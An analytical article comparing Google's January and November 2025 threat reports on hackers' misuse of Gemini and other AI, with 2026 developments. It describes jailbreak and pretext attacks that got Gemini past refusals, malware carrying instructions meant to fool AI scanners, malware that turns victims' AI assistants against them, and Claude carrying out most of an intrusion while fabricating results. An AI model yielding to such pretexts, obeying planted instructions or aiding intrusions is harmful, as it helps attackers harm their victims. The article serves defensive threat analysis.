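# Google's January and November 2025 reports on the misuse of AI by hackers: what changed between them

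## The January 2025 report: what Google examined and what it found

In 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the Google unit that tracks hackers and influence campaigns, published two reports on how hackers and propagandists use generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (29 January 2025) concluded that hostile users of Gemini, Google's AI assistant, worked faster with its help but had gained no new abilities. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (5 November 2025) announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse", in which attackers deploy malware (hostile software) that queries an AI model while it runs. How much attackers actually changed between the two dates depends partly on what GTIG could see in January.

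GTIG combines two older teams, Mandiant Intelligence and the Threat Analysis Group. It tracks threat actors, people or groups who carry out hostile activity online. The January report deals mainly with two kinds of state-linked activity. Google uses the term advanced persistent threat (APT) for government-backed hacking, including espionage and destructive attacks on computer networks. Many of the groups involved have names such as APT42. Information operations (IO) are coordinated, deceptive attempts to influence people online, for example through fake accounts that pose as ordinary citizens.

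GTIG sorted the hacking groups' requests by stage of the attack lifecycle, the usual sequence of steps in an intrusion. Attackers research a target, prepare their tools, deliver them to the victim, exploit a weakness, install software that keeps access open, control that software remotely, and steal or destroy data. Google listed at least one use of Gemini for every stage. In November, it reported that state-backed groups were using AI across the whole lifecycle and presented this as an extension of a January finding.

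### How GTIG gathered its evidence

GTIG began with groups it already tracked. Google follows such groups and their infrastructure through various technical signals, which it can match to activity on its own services. GTIG used these matches to find the prompts that the groups had sent to the Gemini web application, the version of the assistant that people use in a browser. Analysts then reviewed the prompts with help from language models to determine what the groups wanted and whether any of the prompts amounted to a new kind of attack. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget, for its article *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, that the research took place over the course of 2024.

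Working from known identities helps because many of the prompts would look innocent coming from anyone else. One Chinese group asked for help troubleshooting a network tool that many legitimate programmers use. GTIG classed the request as malicious because it knew who was asking, whereas a filter that checked only the wording would probably have let it through.

Google counted groups and gave percentages without totals, so it is hard to say how many prompts GTIG read. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analyzed over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that GTIG had catalogued. They name the January data among their sources, but the 12,000 attempts may not all be Gemini prompts, so the figure is at best a hint at the size of the January dataset.

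Starting with hackers it had already identified also left large gaps in GTIG's analysis. This approach would miss unidentified hackers and members of known groups who kept their Gemini accounts separate from anything Google could recognize, so the most careful users are the most likely to be missing.

GTIG also could not read what people typed into other companies' models. It knew, for instance, that the North Korean group APT43 had visited several public chatbots and image generators, but not why. The best check on this gap is OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), which described five groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia, that had used its services for research, translation, debugging and basic coding. OpenAI judged that its models gave only "limited, incremental" help with malicious tasks. The two companies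 saw much the same thing, which makes Google's January findings more credible. But OpenAI too was describing groups it had identified on its own service, so their agreement is weak evidence about anyone both companies missed.

The most consequential omission, given what Google announced in November, was malware that calls a model by itself. Such a program sends its requests through an API, a connection meant for software, rather than a chatbot's web page, and it can send them to any company's model. At least one example probably existed well before GTIG's report. The Hacker News (2025) described how researchers at the security company SentinelOne found MalTerminal, a program that has OpenAI's GPT-4 write hostile code on demand. It relied on an OpenAI connection that went out of date in early November 2023, which suggests that someone wrote it before then. The researchers found no evidence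 that anyone had used it on a real victim, and it may have been a demonstration or a security team's test tool. MalTerminal therefore does not show that attackers were already using such malware in 2024, but it does show that finding none in a review of Gemini chats is weak evidence that nobody was building it.

### Who used Gemini, and for what

GTIG found hacking groups from more than 20 countries among Gemini's users, and gave details for four of them.

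| Country | Hacking groups using Gemini | IO groups using Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Over 10 | 8 |
| China | Over 20 | 3 |
| North Korea | 9 | None reported |
| Russia | 3 | 4 |

SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* took its headline figure from counts like these, and the four countries in the table alone had more than 40 groups. But a country's number of groups is a poor guide to how much it used Gemini. China had roughly twice as many hacking groups on Gemini as Iran, yet Google found that the Iranians used it most. APT42 alone accounted for over 30% of use by Iranian hacking groups. Iran's IO groups sent three quarters of all prompts from IO groups.

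A few busy groups can produce shares like these. DRAGONBRIDGE, a pro-China influence network, accounted for about three quarters of the Chinese IO activity. The percentages also rank countries only by the Gemini use that GTIG detected, which may be quite different from their overall use of AI.

Almost all the use in the data was for productivity, with hackers doing familiar work faster. APT42 specializes in phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. The group used Gemini to look up policy and defense experts, write material about cybersecurity, tailor text to a US defense organization and translate into fluent English. Phishing crews did all of this before chatbots existed, but a chatbot clearly saves effort for people writing in a foreign language.

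GTIG compared the Chinese groups' requests to those of an IT administrator trying to automate routine tasks. Many seemed to come from hackers who had already broken into a network and wanted to get further in. One group asked how to install a Microsoft Outlook plug-in on every computer without the users noticing. Administrators routinely install software this way, but an intruder could use the same procedure to spread access across an organization.

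Some of the most telling North Korean prompts were about finding work rather than breaking into computers. One group had Gemini draft cover letters and work proposals, and asked about average salaries and jobs on LinkedIn. Any job seeker might have asked the same questions, but Google thought this activity likely served a scheme in which thousands of North Korean IT workers take jobs abroad under false identities and send their wages home to the regime. The scheme had affected hundreds of US-based companies.

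### The missing Russians

GTIG found little use of Gemini by Russian hackers. It saw three groups, and most of their activity looked benign. One group asked Gemini for help with a few coding tasks, such as rewriting publicly available malware in another programming language.

GTIG did not know why Russian use was so low, but it offered three possible explanations. Russian hackers may have stayed off Western-controlled platforms to avoid monitoring, used Russian AI tools or run models on their own machines, or preferred other Western models. There is some evidence for the third explanation, since OpenAI had caught a Russian group using its models for scripting and for research into satellite communications and radar. There is also a little evidence for the second in GTIG's own data. Russian IO groups asked Gemini about tools for building chatbots and working with language models, which GTIG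 read as a possible interest in developing AI on infrastructure the groups control.

All three explanations could be true of different groups, and under any of them a low Gemini count would be a very poor measure of how much Russian hackers used AI. In November, Google reported the first malware it had seen querying a language model in live operations. The malware belonged to a Russian government-backed group and queried a model that was not Google's.

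### Crude attempts on Gemini's safeguards

Google distinguished two ways of abusing a language model. Attackers can use it to speed up their own work, as they did in nearly all the cases GTIG saw, or they can try to make a model or AI agent take a harmful action itself, such as finding and leaking private data. GTIG saw no original or persistent attempts at the kinds of attack on AI systems listed in Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF).

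Google saw a handful of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model do what it was trained to refuse. The people trying them copied public jailbreaks and added a line or two with their own request. Others reworded a refused prompt or sent it again. In one case, a government-backed group pasted in public jailbreaks and asked for several pieces of code. Gemini supplied a simple text-conversion script but refused a follow-up request for the same script in another programming language. The group also used a different jailbreak to ask for a tool to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Gemini refused again, and the group abandoned the session.

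The Chinese group APT41 asked Gemini for details of the systems it runs on and got only general, public information. Several actors asked it for help abusing Google's products, including advanced phishing techniques for Gmail and ways around the checks on new accounts. GTIG reported that none succeeded.

These failures involved requests that were openly malicious or used a known jailbreak, but plain requests often worked. A North Korean group got several versions of code for recording from a webcam, and another received short snippets for checking whether a program is running on a virtual machine, a common way for malware to detect that analysts are studying it. Alex Delamotte, a researcher at SentinelOne, told TechTarget that hackers can get plenty of code that streamlines their operations without violating a model's guardrails. Gemini's safeguards held against crude attacks in 2024, but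 GTIG's January cases barely tested them against a plausible story about who was asking and why.

### Useful, but nothing new

GTIG concluded that AI helps attackers but is "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". It found that groups were using AI to do ordinary work faster and in greater volume, but saw no sign that they were developing novel capabilities. For skilled hackers, Google compared AI to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made toolkits that both professional security testers and criminals use. Less skilled hackers could also learn from AI, which let them build tools and adopt existing techniques sooner.

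The evidence for "nothing new" is fairly consistent. Groups researching software flaws asked about flaws that were already public. GTIG told TechTarget that they also looked up published techniques for avoiding detection and moving deeper into a network. DRAGONBRIDGE had been making videos with AI-generated news presenters since 2022, but these had not attracted significantly more engagement from real viewers. Delamotte said the findings matched what she and other researchers had observed. Sergey Shykevich of the security company Check Point agreed, and had not yet seen AI produce sophisticated or previously unseen malware.

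Tests of a model from the time support the same conclusion. Rodriguez and colleagues gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 hacking challenges, with up to 30 commands for each. It solved 11: both of the trivial ones, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. It often made simple syntax errors or kept trying small variations on a failed idea. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They also work for Google, but their tests, unlike a review of prompts, did not depend on which hackers GTIG had identified.

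It is less clear whether the absence of novelty should reassure anyone. Rodriguez and colleagues see a risk both in AI that enables more people to launch sophisticated attacks and in AI that increases the speed and scale of attacks. They think the main danger is that AI will greatly reduce the work needed for stages of an attack that used to take experts months. An old technique can do far more damage once many more people can use it. GTIG's data could not settle how far this had gone, because it showed what groups asked for but not how many hours they saved or how many more victims they reached. The nearest thing to a measure of results was Google's statement that it had not seen attackers become any better at getting past the company's own defenses.

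GTIG also limited its judgment to "current" language models "on their own", which it said were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. These qualifications matter because Google also warned that new models and agentic systems, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, were appearing all the time, and that it expected attackers to adopt them. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote more bluntly in a post on the day of the report's release that defenders were "still ahead — for now". GTIG's latest edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dated 16 November 2026, is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

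## The malware behind the November 2025 claim of a new phase

In November, nine months after concluding that AI had given hackers no new abilities, GTIG reported that attackers no longer used AI only to work faster and were now "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". Google called the malware novel because it could alter its behavior while running, typically by sending a request to a language model and acting on the reply. Google calls this technique "just-in-time" AI.

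Conventional malware contains its instructions. Antivirus companies can therefore study one copy, pick out distinctive pieces of code and block other files that contain them. Malware that gets new instructions from a model gives them less fixed code to match, and in principle it could adapt to whatever computer it infects without an attacker directing it.

Google supported its claim with five malware families, which are groups of programs that share much of their code. Attackers had used three of them in real operations, but none of those three rewrote itself. The only family designed to rewrite itself was unfinished.

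### Deploying or experimenting?

Google published two shorter texts on the same day, and both are more cautious in places. Sandra Joyce, the vice president in charge of Google's threat intelligence, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2025) that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" AI-enabled malware. A post on Google's main blog (Google, 2025) also described adversaries as "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations".

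Neither text is cautious throughout. In her next paragraph, Joyce describes a shift "from experimentation to wider takeup of tools", which is nearly the opposite of what she had just written. The blog post lists malware that changes its own code as it runs among the tools bad actors were already using. The full report is more cautious after its headline. Google called the malware "nascent" and wrote that it was only starting to see this kind of activity.

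The phrase "experimenting with deploying" fits the evidence best because it allows for a few real operations without implying that the technique had become a normal part of hacking.

### A wider search

Google's January report relied on Gemini chats, while its November report drew on what Google called the "broader threat landscape", including malware that used other companies' models.

None of the five malware families uses Gemini's web page, so the January review would have missed them even if they had existed in 2024. Some of the difference between the two reports therefore comes from the November report's wider search.

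But a wider search cannot explain all of the difference between the two reports. Google first saw Russian hackers using one of the malware families in June 2025, and another appeared in an attack that August. As far as anyone has reported, both operations began well after the January report came out.

### What the five families do

| Family | Calls a model while running? | Whose model? | Rewrites itself? | Seen in real operations? |
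|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | No | None | No | Yes |
| PROMPTFLUX | Yes | Google's Gemini | Intended, but unfinished | No |
| PROMPTLOCK | Yes | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, run locally | No, but it generates new scripts | No, a university prototype |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Yes | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, through Hugging Face | No | Yes, against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Yes | AI tools already on the victim's computer | No | Yes |

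Google said **PROMPTSTEAL** was the first malware it had seen querying a language model in a live operation. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, had already described the program, under the name LAMEHUG, on 17 July 2025 in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software*. The attackers had broken into an email account and used it to send government bodies emails that appeared to come from a ministry official, with the program hidden in an attachment.

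Once running, the program poses as an image generator. In the background, it sends requests in plain English to a model on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The model returns Windows commands, which the program runs without checking. The commands collect information about the computer and copy office documents and PDFs from the user's folders, and the program sends the results to the attackers.

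The malware makes modest use of AI. Its requests to the model are fixed, so it looks for the same kinds of material on every computer, and the model determines only the wording of the commands. A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, and APT28, the Russian government-backed group that Google named as the user, has such programmers. Leaving the commands out of the file may have made it look less suspicious, but that is a much smaller gain than having the model determine what the malware does.

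Google attributed the operation to APT28 without qualification. CERT-UA expressed only "moderate confidence" in the link in a summary later that month, *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025). The security company Cato Networks (2025) accepted the attribution but judged the malware to be a proof of concept, a way for a state group to explore what language models could add to its operations. That is compatible with Google's account, since a group can run an experiment on real targets. Neither Google nor CERT-UA said how many victims there were or what the attackers obtained.

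**PROMPTFLUX** comes closest to the malware in Google's headline. It is a dropper, a program that puts other malware on a computer, and Google found it in early June 2025. A module named "Thinking Robot" periodically prompts Gemini for code that will get past antivirus software. Every hour, one version requests a complete rewrite of the program, with an instruction to preserve the part that makes the request. Each new copy could then produce another, and a scanner that recognized one copy might miss the next.

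Google found that the malware's function for updating itself was unfinished and switched off, although the malware did save Gemini's replies to a log. The developer had also limited how often the malware could contact Gemini. Google concluded that the malware, as it stood, showed no ability to compromise a device or network. Google could not identify the developer, though the file names resembled those that criminals use to lure a wide range of victims.

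Attackers did not create **PROMPTLOCK**. The security company ESET (2025) found it on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with many antivirus products, and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. PROMPTLOCK used a small OpenAI model running on a local machine to write scripts that searched for files, copied them off the victim's computer and encrypted them.

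Researchers at New York University then came forward as the program's creators. They had caused the confusion by uploading their prototype to VirusTotal, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. NYU's Tandon School of Engineering wrote in *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* that ESET had mistaken the prototype for an active threat. That is a little unfair to ESET, whose announcement had said that the program was probably a proof of concept or unfinished and that nobody had seen it in an attack.

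The research behind it shows that the technique can work. In *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), a team led by the doctoral candidate Md Raz found that even modest models with downloadable weights could run an attack from the first search of a computer to a tailored ransom note. But the team tested this under controlled conditions and left out features that a criminal would probably want, such as ways to keep access to a machine, spread to other computers and avoid detection with advanced methods.

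Google correctly labeled PROMPTLOCK experimental and a proof of concept, but it did not mention the university and put the program in a section about threat actors developing new AI capabilities. Without PROMPTLOCK, Google had four malware families as evidence of what attackers were doing.

**QUIETVAULT** has the clearest link to serious harm. It steals programmers' access keys for GitHub, which stores code, and npm, which distributes JavaScript packages. It also uses any AI assistants already installed on the computer to search for other secrets. It then posts what it finds to a public GitHub repository, where the attackers can collect it.

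Google did not name the attack in which it saw QUIETVAULT. The cloud security company Wiz traces the malware to a compromise of Nx, a popular tool for building software. Ashish Kurmi (2025) of StepSecurity, another security company, dated the start of the compromise to the evening of 26 August 2025. The malicious versions of Nx stayed online for just over five hours, and thousands of developers may have been exposed. Kurmi listed Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q among the AI assistants that the malware tried to use.

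At one organization, an intruder went from a developer's computer to full control of its cloud systems within about 72 hours. How much AI contributed is unclear. Wiz says the malware used the victim's AI assistant to gather credentials, including GitHub keys, whereas Google says QUIETVAULT steals those keys itself and uses AI to look for anything else of value. The later steps Wiz describes did not depend on AI. The intruder used a stolen key to explore the victim's GitHub account, extracted more secrets with a legitimate tool and exploited the trust the victim had set up between GitHub and Amazon's cloud.

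**FRUITSHELL** is an odd fit for the list because its behavior does not change while it runs. It gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and anyone can download it. Its AI component is a set of written instructions in the code, meant to mislead security products that use language models to inspect files. This is a new way to hide from defenders who use AI, and attackers have also used it in email. The Hacker News described a fake invoice with hidden instructions for AI scanners to treat the message as safe.

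### How the headline combines them

Google named PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL as its examples of just-in-time AI, and wrote that these tools generate malicious scripts, disguise their own code to avoid detection and have AI models create functions on demand. This description fits the two families taken together but is misleading about each one. PROMPTSTEAL was used against real targets, but it does not use AI to rewrite itself. Google found newer samples with better-disguised code, but presented these as signs that the developers were still working on the program. PROMPTFLUX was meant to rewrite itself, but it could not yet compromise a device.

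Even specialists confused the malware families with one another. For *AI Autopsy*, Kate O'Flaherty (2025) asked several of them about the findings. David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro told her that all the samples called Gemini to modify their source code, which is true only of PROMPTFLUX. Rik Ferguson of Forescout said that both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL used a model to mutate.

Google could have accurately made the narrower claim that, by November 2025, a state-backed group had tried malware that gets commands from a language model, criminals had used victims' own AI assistants against them, and someone was trying to build malware that rewrites itself. That is still a real change from January, when Google reported nothing similar.

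### Was it the first?

Google wrote that GTIG had identified such malware for the first time, and that APT28's operation was "our first observation" of it in live use. Google did not claim that nobody had built such a program before.

SentinelOne's researchers dated an earlier program of this kind, MalTerminal, to before November 2023. It used GPT-4 to generate either ransomware or code for controlling a computer remotely, depending on which the operator picked from a menu. The researchers found it alongside a defensive tool that uses GPT to check whether a file is malicious, which makes it more likely that MalTerminal came from someone studying the problem than from a criminal. Google's claim of a "first" therefore holds for live operations, but the technique itself is older.

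SentinelOne found MalTerminal by exploiting a weakness in this kind of malware. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro explain in *LABScon25 Replay* that a program calling a commercial model usually has to carry an access key and the text of its requests, and defenders can search for both. The researchers searched a year's uploads to VirusTotal and found more than 7,000 files containing such keys. Most of these may have been harmless, so the researchers also read the requests inside them to determine each program's purpose. Such malware may contain less recognizable attack code, but it often contains a plain-English description of what it is meant to do.

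### The case that the malware was weak

Some security professionals thought Google had overstated the importance of its samples. Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, told O’Flaherty that the discoveries were "pretty minor". He cited the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who argued that PROMPTFLUX has no method of its own for avoiding antivirus software and requests one from Gemini. Gee added that Gemini cannot provide one, so the malware does not work.

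The objection is sound for the version that Google found, which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and already dated model. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the design, because the malware's author could easily switch to a more capable model, although a newer model might also be better at refusing its requests.

Other critics pointed to detection rates. Martin Kraemer of the security company KnowBe4 said that more than a third of leading scanners on VirusTotal caught PROMPTLOCK and more than half caught QUIETVAULT. But these figures date from November, months after both programs had become public, and antivirus companies had had time to add them to their lists. Because the Nx attack was over in five hours, the more relevant figure is how many products would have stopped QUIETVAULT that night.

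Sancho argued that malware of this kind breaks easily because it depends on someone else's service. He said Google had disabled the keys the malware used, so new infections were already ineffective. He also thought that a connection to Gemini would give the malware away on a network where nobody uses Gemini.

Blocking the malware's access to its AI model works well against PROMPTFLUX and much less well against the others. Cato Networks counted about 270 Hugging Face keys in APT28's malware, so blocking one would have achieved little. PROMPTLOCK's model runs locally, so no outside company can cut it off. QUIETVAULT uses AI assistants that the victim installed and signed in to, and connections to AI companies are normal on a programmer's computer.

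The three malware families that Google listed as seen in operations are the best test of the critics' case. FRUITSHELL hardly counts against it, because it does not call a model. PROMPTSTEAL shows that a capable state group thought the technique worth trying, but there is no evidence that it worked better than ordinary malware. QUIETVAULT is the strongest counterexample, since it reached real developers and led to a serious intrusion. The critics were right that self-rewriting malware was not yet a practical threat, but their case was weaker against malware that uses the victim's own AI tools.

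John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, conceded much of this to O'Flaherty. He said most of the activity was experimental but called it "a step forward from hypothetical", and he expected it to become practical before long. Gee advised dealing with ordinary weaknesses first. Large companies still lost months of business because someone had phoned a help desk and asked for a password reset.

### How much of it reaches real computers

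The best available count of AI-enabled malware comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Sara McBroom gathered 405 samples that involved AI in some way and found that only 12, or about 3%, had turned up on customers' computers. Most of the rest were research code, files that companies had used to test their own defenses, and ordinary malware with the name of an AI product attached.

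This supports one of the critics' points, that a large number of samples in public collections does not indicate a large number of attacks. But 12 samples can account for many more than 12 incidents. One of them, a fake recipe application, reached more than 50 organizations, although Palo Alto Networks reported that its products blocked it everywhere.

Unit 42 concluded that AI changes how people write malware but not how the malware runs. That may well be true of the 12 samples, most of which were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers think was written partly with AI. But Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running, so they are weak evidence about the kind of malware that Google announced. In a separate, undated article, Unit 42 reported no "meaningful shift in capabilities" from AI-enabled attacks, and argued that the methods for breaking into a computer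 depend on that computer's technology, whatever tools the attacker uses.

A bigger problem is that Unit 42's data from customers' computers covers only December 2024 to June 2025, although it published its count in August 2026. The data ends in the month when Google first saw APT28 using PROMPTSTEAL, and two months before the Nx attack. The count therefore cannot show whether malware that calls a model became more common after Google announced a new phase.

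## How hostile use of AI changed between the reports and through 2026

Much of Google's November report, like January's, described what hackers and propagandists asked Gemini to do. Those requests had changed much less than the November headline about malware suggests. Bigger changes came in 2026, and they were rather different from the self-altering malware that Google had announced.

### Mostly the same requests

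Google's November report has seven notes headed "Mitigations". In four of them, Google called the activity similar to the productivity use it had found in January. Those four cover a China-linked group working on cloud systems, the North Korean group UNC1069, Iran's APT42, and influence operations.

| Users | Requests reported in January | Requests reported in November |
|---|---|---|
| APT42 (Iran) | Phishing material, translation, research on defense experts and public software flaws | Phishing material, translation, research on Israeli defense, a tool for querying personal data |
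| APT41 (China) | Details of Gemini's own systems | Code for several hacking tools, ways to disguise code |
| North Korean groups | Research on targets and cryptocurrency, malware code, job applications | Research on cryptocurrency and software flaws, messages to trick victims, code to steal cryptocurrency |
| IO groups | Research, articles, translation, ways to automate distribution | Research, articles, translation, tools to automate some of their work |

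Google repeated its January report's comparison of AI to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike almost word for word. Influence operations changed least. Google never found the articles that the groups behind them prepared with Gemini's help, and it saw no evidence that the groups' attempts at automation had worked.

Some of what Google called productivity looks like more than saved time. The China-linked group used Gemini at several stages of an intrusion campaign, including on cloud systems and other technology that it did not know well. For example, it had access keys for Amazon's cloud and asked Gemini how to use them. A group that learns to attack unfamiliar systems gains a capability that is new to it, and Google's two categories do not cover that. Google could still reasonably say that AI had produced nothing novel, because other hackers already knew these techniques.

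The Iranian group APT42 tried to use Gemini to build a "Data Processing Agent" that would turn plain-language questions into database queries. The tool was meant to link a phone number to its owner, track a person's travel or list people with something in common. Google did not say whether it worked. An analyst could write such queries by hand, which may be why Google counted the project as productivity. But with such a tool, a government that monitors its critics could have many more staff search a large store of personal records. Google had reported in January that Iranian groups used Gemini to research individual dissidents.

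Google's headings could also make ordinary use sound new. Another North Korean group, UNC4899, had used Gemini to write code, research ways to exploit software flaws and improve its tools. Google thought the group was probably preparing to attack web browsers and devices at the edge of company networks. Google put this work under the heading "Attempting to Develop Novel Capabilities with AI", although in January it had filed similar requests under productivity.

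### Pretexts that worked

The hackers who pasted public jailbreaks into Gemini in 2024 failed to get past its safeguards. In November 2025, Google described a China-linked user who got past a refusal by lying about who they were and why they were asking.

The user asked Gemini to identify weaknesses in a system that someone had already broken into, and Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The user then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag competition, in which people practice hacking on systems set up for the purpose. This time Gemini gave information that could help an attacker exploit the real system. The user seemed to learn from this and made the same claim in later requests about phishing and exploiting software.

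Claiming to be in a competition works because it makes a hostile request look like a common legitimate one. It takes no more expertise than copying a jailbreak, so its use does not show that attackers had become more skillful. Google acknowledged that the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant. In January, it had said that Gemini's safeguards "restricted content that would enhance adversary capabilities" in the cases it studied, but the November case shows that they did not always do so.

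Pretexts seem to have become routine after that. Google reported in February 2026 that the Chinese group APT31 had posed as a security researcher while asking Gemini to analyze weaknesses in specific US targets. In May, Google wrote that hackers often had Gemini play a security expert and made up a story to go with it.

The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros, also known as MuddyWater, posed as a student working on a final project and as someone writing a paper. The AI refused some of its requests, and Google did not say how much help the group eventually got with these stories. The group had been moving from publicly available tools to its own malware, which Google considered an advance in the group's abilities.

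It was also careless. When it asked for help with a script, it pasted in code containing its control server's internet address and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign.

Google's January report suggested that Russian groups were avoiding Western platforms, which seems plausible because AI companies can see how hackers use their models. By 2026, others were taking similar precautions. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) described a suspected China-linked operation that ran freely downloadable models inside victims' cloud systems, where AI companies could not monitor the prompts. If more groups do this, Google will learn less about the most capable ones from monitoring Gemini.

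### The market for criminal AI tools

In January, Google described a growing underground market for language models without safeguards. Sellers advertised FraudGPT on Telegram as having no limitations, and promoted WormGPT as an "uncensored" model that could write malware. According to press reports, criminals had used WormGPT to make fraudulent business emails more persuasive.

By November, Google judged that the market for AI hacking tools had matured. Sellers on English- and Russian-language forums offered tools that combined several functions, including malware development and research into software flaws. They advertised almost all the notable tools as able to help with phishing. They had also copied the pricing of ordinary software, putting advertisements in the free version and charging subscriptions for extra features such as image generation.

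Google's evidence for this came largely from advertisements and forum posts, which reflect what sellers think criminals want but don't reliably indicate how many people buy the tools or how well they work.

Google reported in February 2026 that an AI product called Xanthorox ran on several commercial and third-party AI products, including Gemini, connected with open-source software. Its sellers had advertised it as a custom, privately hosted AI that could generate malware and phishing material on its own. Customers who chose it for privacy were therefore relying on outside companies that might be able to see what they were doing. Google concluded that hackers struggle to build their own models and depend on established ones. By late 2025, the packaging of such products had probably matured more than the AI.

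Hackers depended on commercial models, so they also needed reliable access to them. In February, Google described a black market in stolen access keys. By May, it had found China-linked groups turning to software that registers premium accounts automatically or pools accounts from several AI companies, so a group loses little access when a company closes one account.

### No counts in November

In January, Google said how many groups from each of four countries had used Gemini and gave rough shares of their activity. The text of the November report contains no such figures, so readers cannot tell whether hostile use of Gemini grew, shrank or shifted between countries.

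Google chose the examples in the November report, and there are so many that this gap is easy to miss. A dozen cases could be drawn from the activity of a dozen groups or of several hundred. The gap matters most for hackers who told Gemini a false story to get its help. Readers don't know how many tried this or how many succeeded, so they cannot tell whether Gemini failed rarely or all the time.

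The November report also lacks new figures for Russia, which might have shown whether January's low count had lasted. In it, Google named North Korea, Iran and China as the countries whose hackers were misusing Gemini throughout their operations, but not Russia. Russian groups may still have been avoiding Gemini, or Google may have had no Russian case that it wanted to publish.

Google had already shown that it could produce such counts, and a second set would have given readers at least a rough comparison. It would not have been conclusive, because a rise in the number of groups could have come from better detection or the general spread of AI, as well as from more determined misuse.

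Google's later statements do not fill the gap. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) quotes Hultquist as saying it was now safe to assume that every threat actor uses AI for something, which is a working assumption rather than a measurement. If he is right, the number of groups using AI no longer matters much, and it would be more useful to know how many more victims AI lets them reach and how much faster it lets them work.

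Google's January 2025 report mostly gave evidence of hackers' prompts, not of the attacks that followed. Its February 2026 report began to connect the two. It described a group, UNC6418, that used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Soon afterward, the group targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defense sector.

### Hackers hand over more of the work

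Eight days after Google's November report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and succeeded in a small number of cases. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few important decisions. The hackers used a pretext here too, telling Claude it was working for a security company on defensive tests.

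Claude sometimes made up results, including login details that did not work, so people still had to check what it reported. Even so, the campaign was a bigger change from what Google described in January than any of the malware in Google's November report, because Claude carried out much of an intrusion, while PROMPTSTEAL used a model to write a few commands. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, before Google published its November findings, but Google could not see what people typed into Claude.

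Google's next report, in February 2026, was more restrained than its November one. Google said it had not yet seen government-backed hackers or IO groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". It saw growing interest in AI agents and found one tool that advertised them, but had no evidence of anyone using such capabilities in real attacks. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account unless Google was describing only what it had seen itself.

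Less than four weeks later, Mandiant, another part of Google, used much stronger language about the same period. Its *AI risk and resilience* (2026) said that attackers had moved from experiments to "full operationalization" of AI in 2025, with tools that rewrite code and agents that need little human oversight. Anthropic's case supports the claim about agents, but the claim about rewriting code goes further than Google's November evidence, in which the only malware designed to rewrite itself was unfinished.

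### An unknown flaw

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed hackers had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw the maker does not yet know about. Criminal groups had planned to use this exploit against many targets at once. It bypassed the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular tool for managing computer systems, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google worked with the tool's maker and thought it might have stopped the attack before it began.

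Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped the criminals find and exploit the flaw, though it did not think they had used Gemini. The code contained many teaching-style comments and a made-up severity score, and it was as neat as a textbook example.

This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google's better argument is based on the type of flaw, which makes discovery by AI plausible but does not prove it. The developer had written an exception into the program that contradicted its login rules. Conventional scanning tools often miss mistakes like this because they look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, whereas a language model can read the code and detect that it does not do what the developer intended.

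Even on the cautious reading, criminals had used AI to prepare an attack through a flaw unknown to the product's maker, whereas the groups in January's report had asked about publicly known flaws.

Google wrote in the same report that hackers, like everyone else, still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting. But some were using it to do familiar work on a scale that people could hardly manage. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. This could give the group far more ways into its targets' systems, and Google thought that building such a large collection of exploits would be impractical without AI.

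### From six hours to no human in the loop

The credential theft that Google reported in September 2026 is a clearer case of agents carrying out an attack. According to SiliconANGLE, an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organization's cloud systems and built a set of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents searched for weaknesses and stole thousands of login credentials belonging to other parties, fixing problems and changing internet addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own systems.

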